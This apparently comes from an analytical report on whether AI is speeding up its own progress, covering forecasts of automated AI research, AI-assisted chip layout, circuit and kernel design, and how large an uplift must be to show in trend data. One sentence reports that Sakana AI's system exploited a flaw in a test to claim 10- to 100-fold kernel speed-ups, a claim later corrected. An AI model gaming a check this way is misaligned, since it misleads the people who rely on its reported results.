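A self-sustaining acceleration could also be brief, because AI may speed up only some parts of training. If a process has two steps that use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one, the process becomes twice as efficient and then stops improving until someone improves the other step. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes a related argument by economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

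Others expect a turning point soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor without people. thezvi thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and saw signs that AI's autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

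The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because persistence helps in both and both offer many easy gains that nobody has had time to pursue. In mathematics, AI went from failing at four-digit sums to tackling famous open problems within three years. But a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while researchers may need a large, expensive experiment to learn whether a new training method works. AI may therefore improve more slowly at AI research than it did at mathematics, at least where small experiments are misleading.

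Clark's forecast is about automation, which does not guarantee acceleration if each improvement is harder to find than the last. In a METR study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters addressed acceleration more directly by estimating how likely the growth rate of effective compute was to triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of past predictions. Both groups answered before the developments of 2026.

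### AI in chip design and manufacturing

Two of the feedback loops on Ord's list involve hardware. AI could design better chips for existing factories, or develop better ways of making chips. Companies already use AI for both, but the gains are smaller than in software, and most of the figures come from the companies themselves.

The best-known case is chip layout. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported that a learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. Google used the method for its own AI chips. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego, including the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng, tried to reproduce the work and found that commercial software and an older search method often produced better layouts. Google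 replied that the group had skipped the system's pre-training and given it far too little compute. Layout has clearly become faster than by hand, but researchers still dispute whether the AI method beats good conventional software.

Nvidia reported in 2022 that AI had designed a 64-bit adder circuit that was 25% smaller than a leading commercial tool's and just as fast. The H100 generation of chips contains nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits. These circuits are small parts of a chip with 80 billion transistors, so a 25% saving on each makes little difference to the whole chip.

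Kernels, the small programs that carry out the arithmetic on a chip, can improve without a new factory. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, made one important kernel 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AI chips have recently improved by 1% about every nine days. Kernels also have limited room to improve, since one that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

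Claims of faster kernels need independent checks. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced 10-fold to 100-fold speed-ups, then corrected the claim after users found that its system had exploited a flaw in the test.

In chip manufacturing, Nvidia says that its software calculates the masks used to print patterns on silicon about 40 times as fast, and that generative AI roughly doubles the speed again. The 40-fold gain comes from running the calculation on GPUs instead of CPUs. Faster mask calculations reduce the time needed to prepare a new chip, but they do not speed up the chemical and mechanical steps that follow.

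None of this has visibly changed the price-performance trend, which was no steeper from 2023 to 2025 than over the whole period from 2016 to 2025. AI tools may still have helped keep the trend going. The 2025 chips were also designed before the 2026 models existed, so any effect of those models would appear only in later chips.

### How large and lasting an uplift must be

Doubling the speed of all the research behind a technology halves its doubling time, at least at first. The more uneven the data, the harder this change is to see. The capabilities index normally rises by about 15 points a year, but so unevenly that a score less than about five points above the old trend is hard to distinguish from noise.

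| Effect on the rate of progress | Extra points after a year | Time to a five-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 (the worked example) | 1.2 | 4 years |
| 1.2 | 3 | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 7.5 | 8 months |
| 2 | 15 | 4 months |

A company can thus have AI write 90% of its code for years before its models depart noticeably from the old trend.

These times assume that the effect lasts, which requires the uplift to keep growing. With Cunningham and colleagues' figures and λ at 1, a one-time doubling of research speed at first doubles the pace at which algorithms improve. But the easier ideas then run out sooner, and half of the extra pace is gone after about four months. The algorithms end up twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which is worth about 4.5 index points, slightly less than the lead needed to notice the effect. To keep algorithms improving at twice the old pace, research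 effort would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, so the uplift would have to triple every year.

An even larger speedup could go unnoticed in hardware data. Epoch AI's estimate of growth in AI chips' performance per dollar, based on almost three years of sales, has an interval of 36% to 66% a year. If research had run a quarter faster throughout that period, the resulting growth rate would still fall within that interval. Doubling the speed of research would cut the doubling time from 1.7 years to ten months, but that is close to Nordhaus's eleven months for 1985–1995, when people did the research. The speedup would also have to last longer than one generation of chips to be detectable, because performance per dollar jumps whenever buyers move to a new design.
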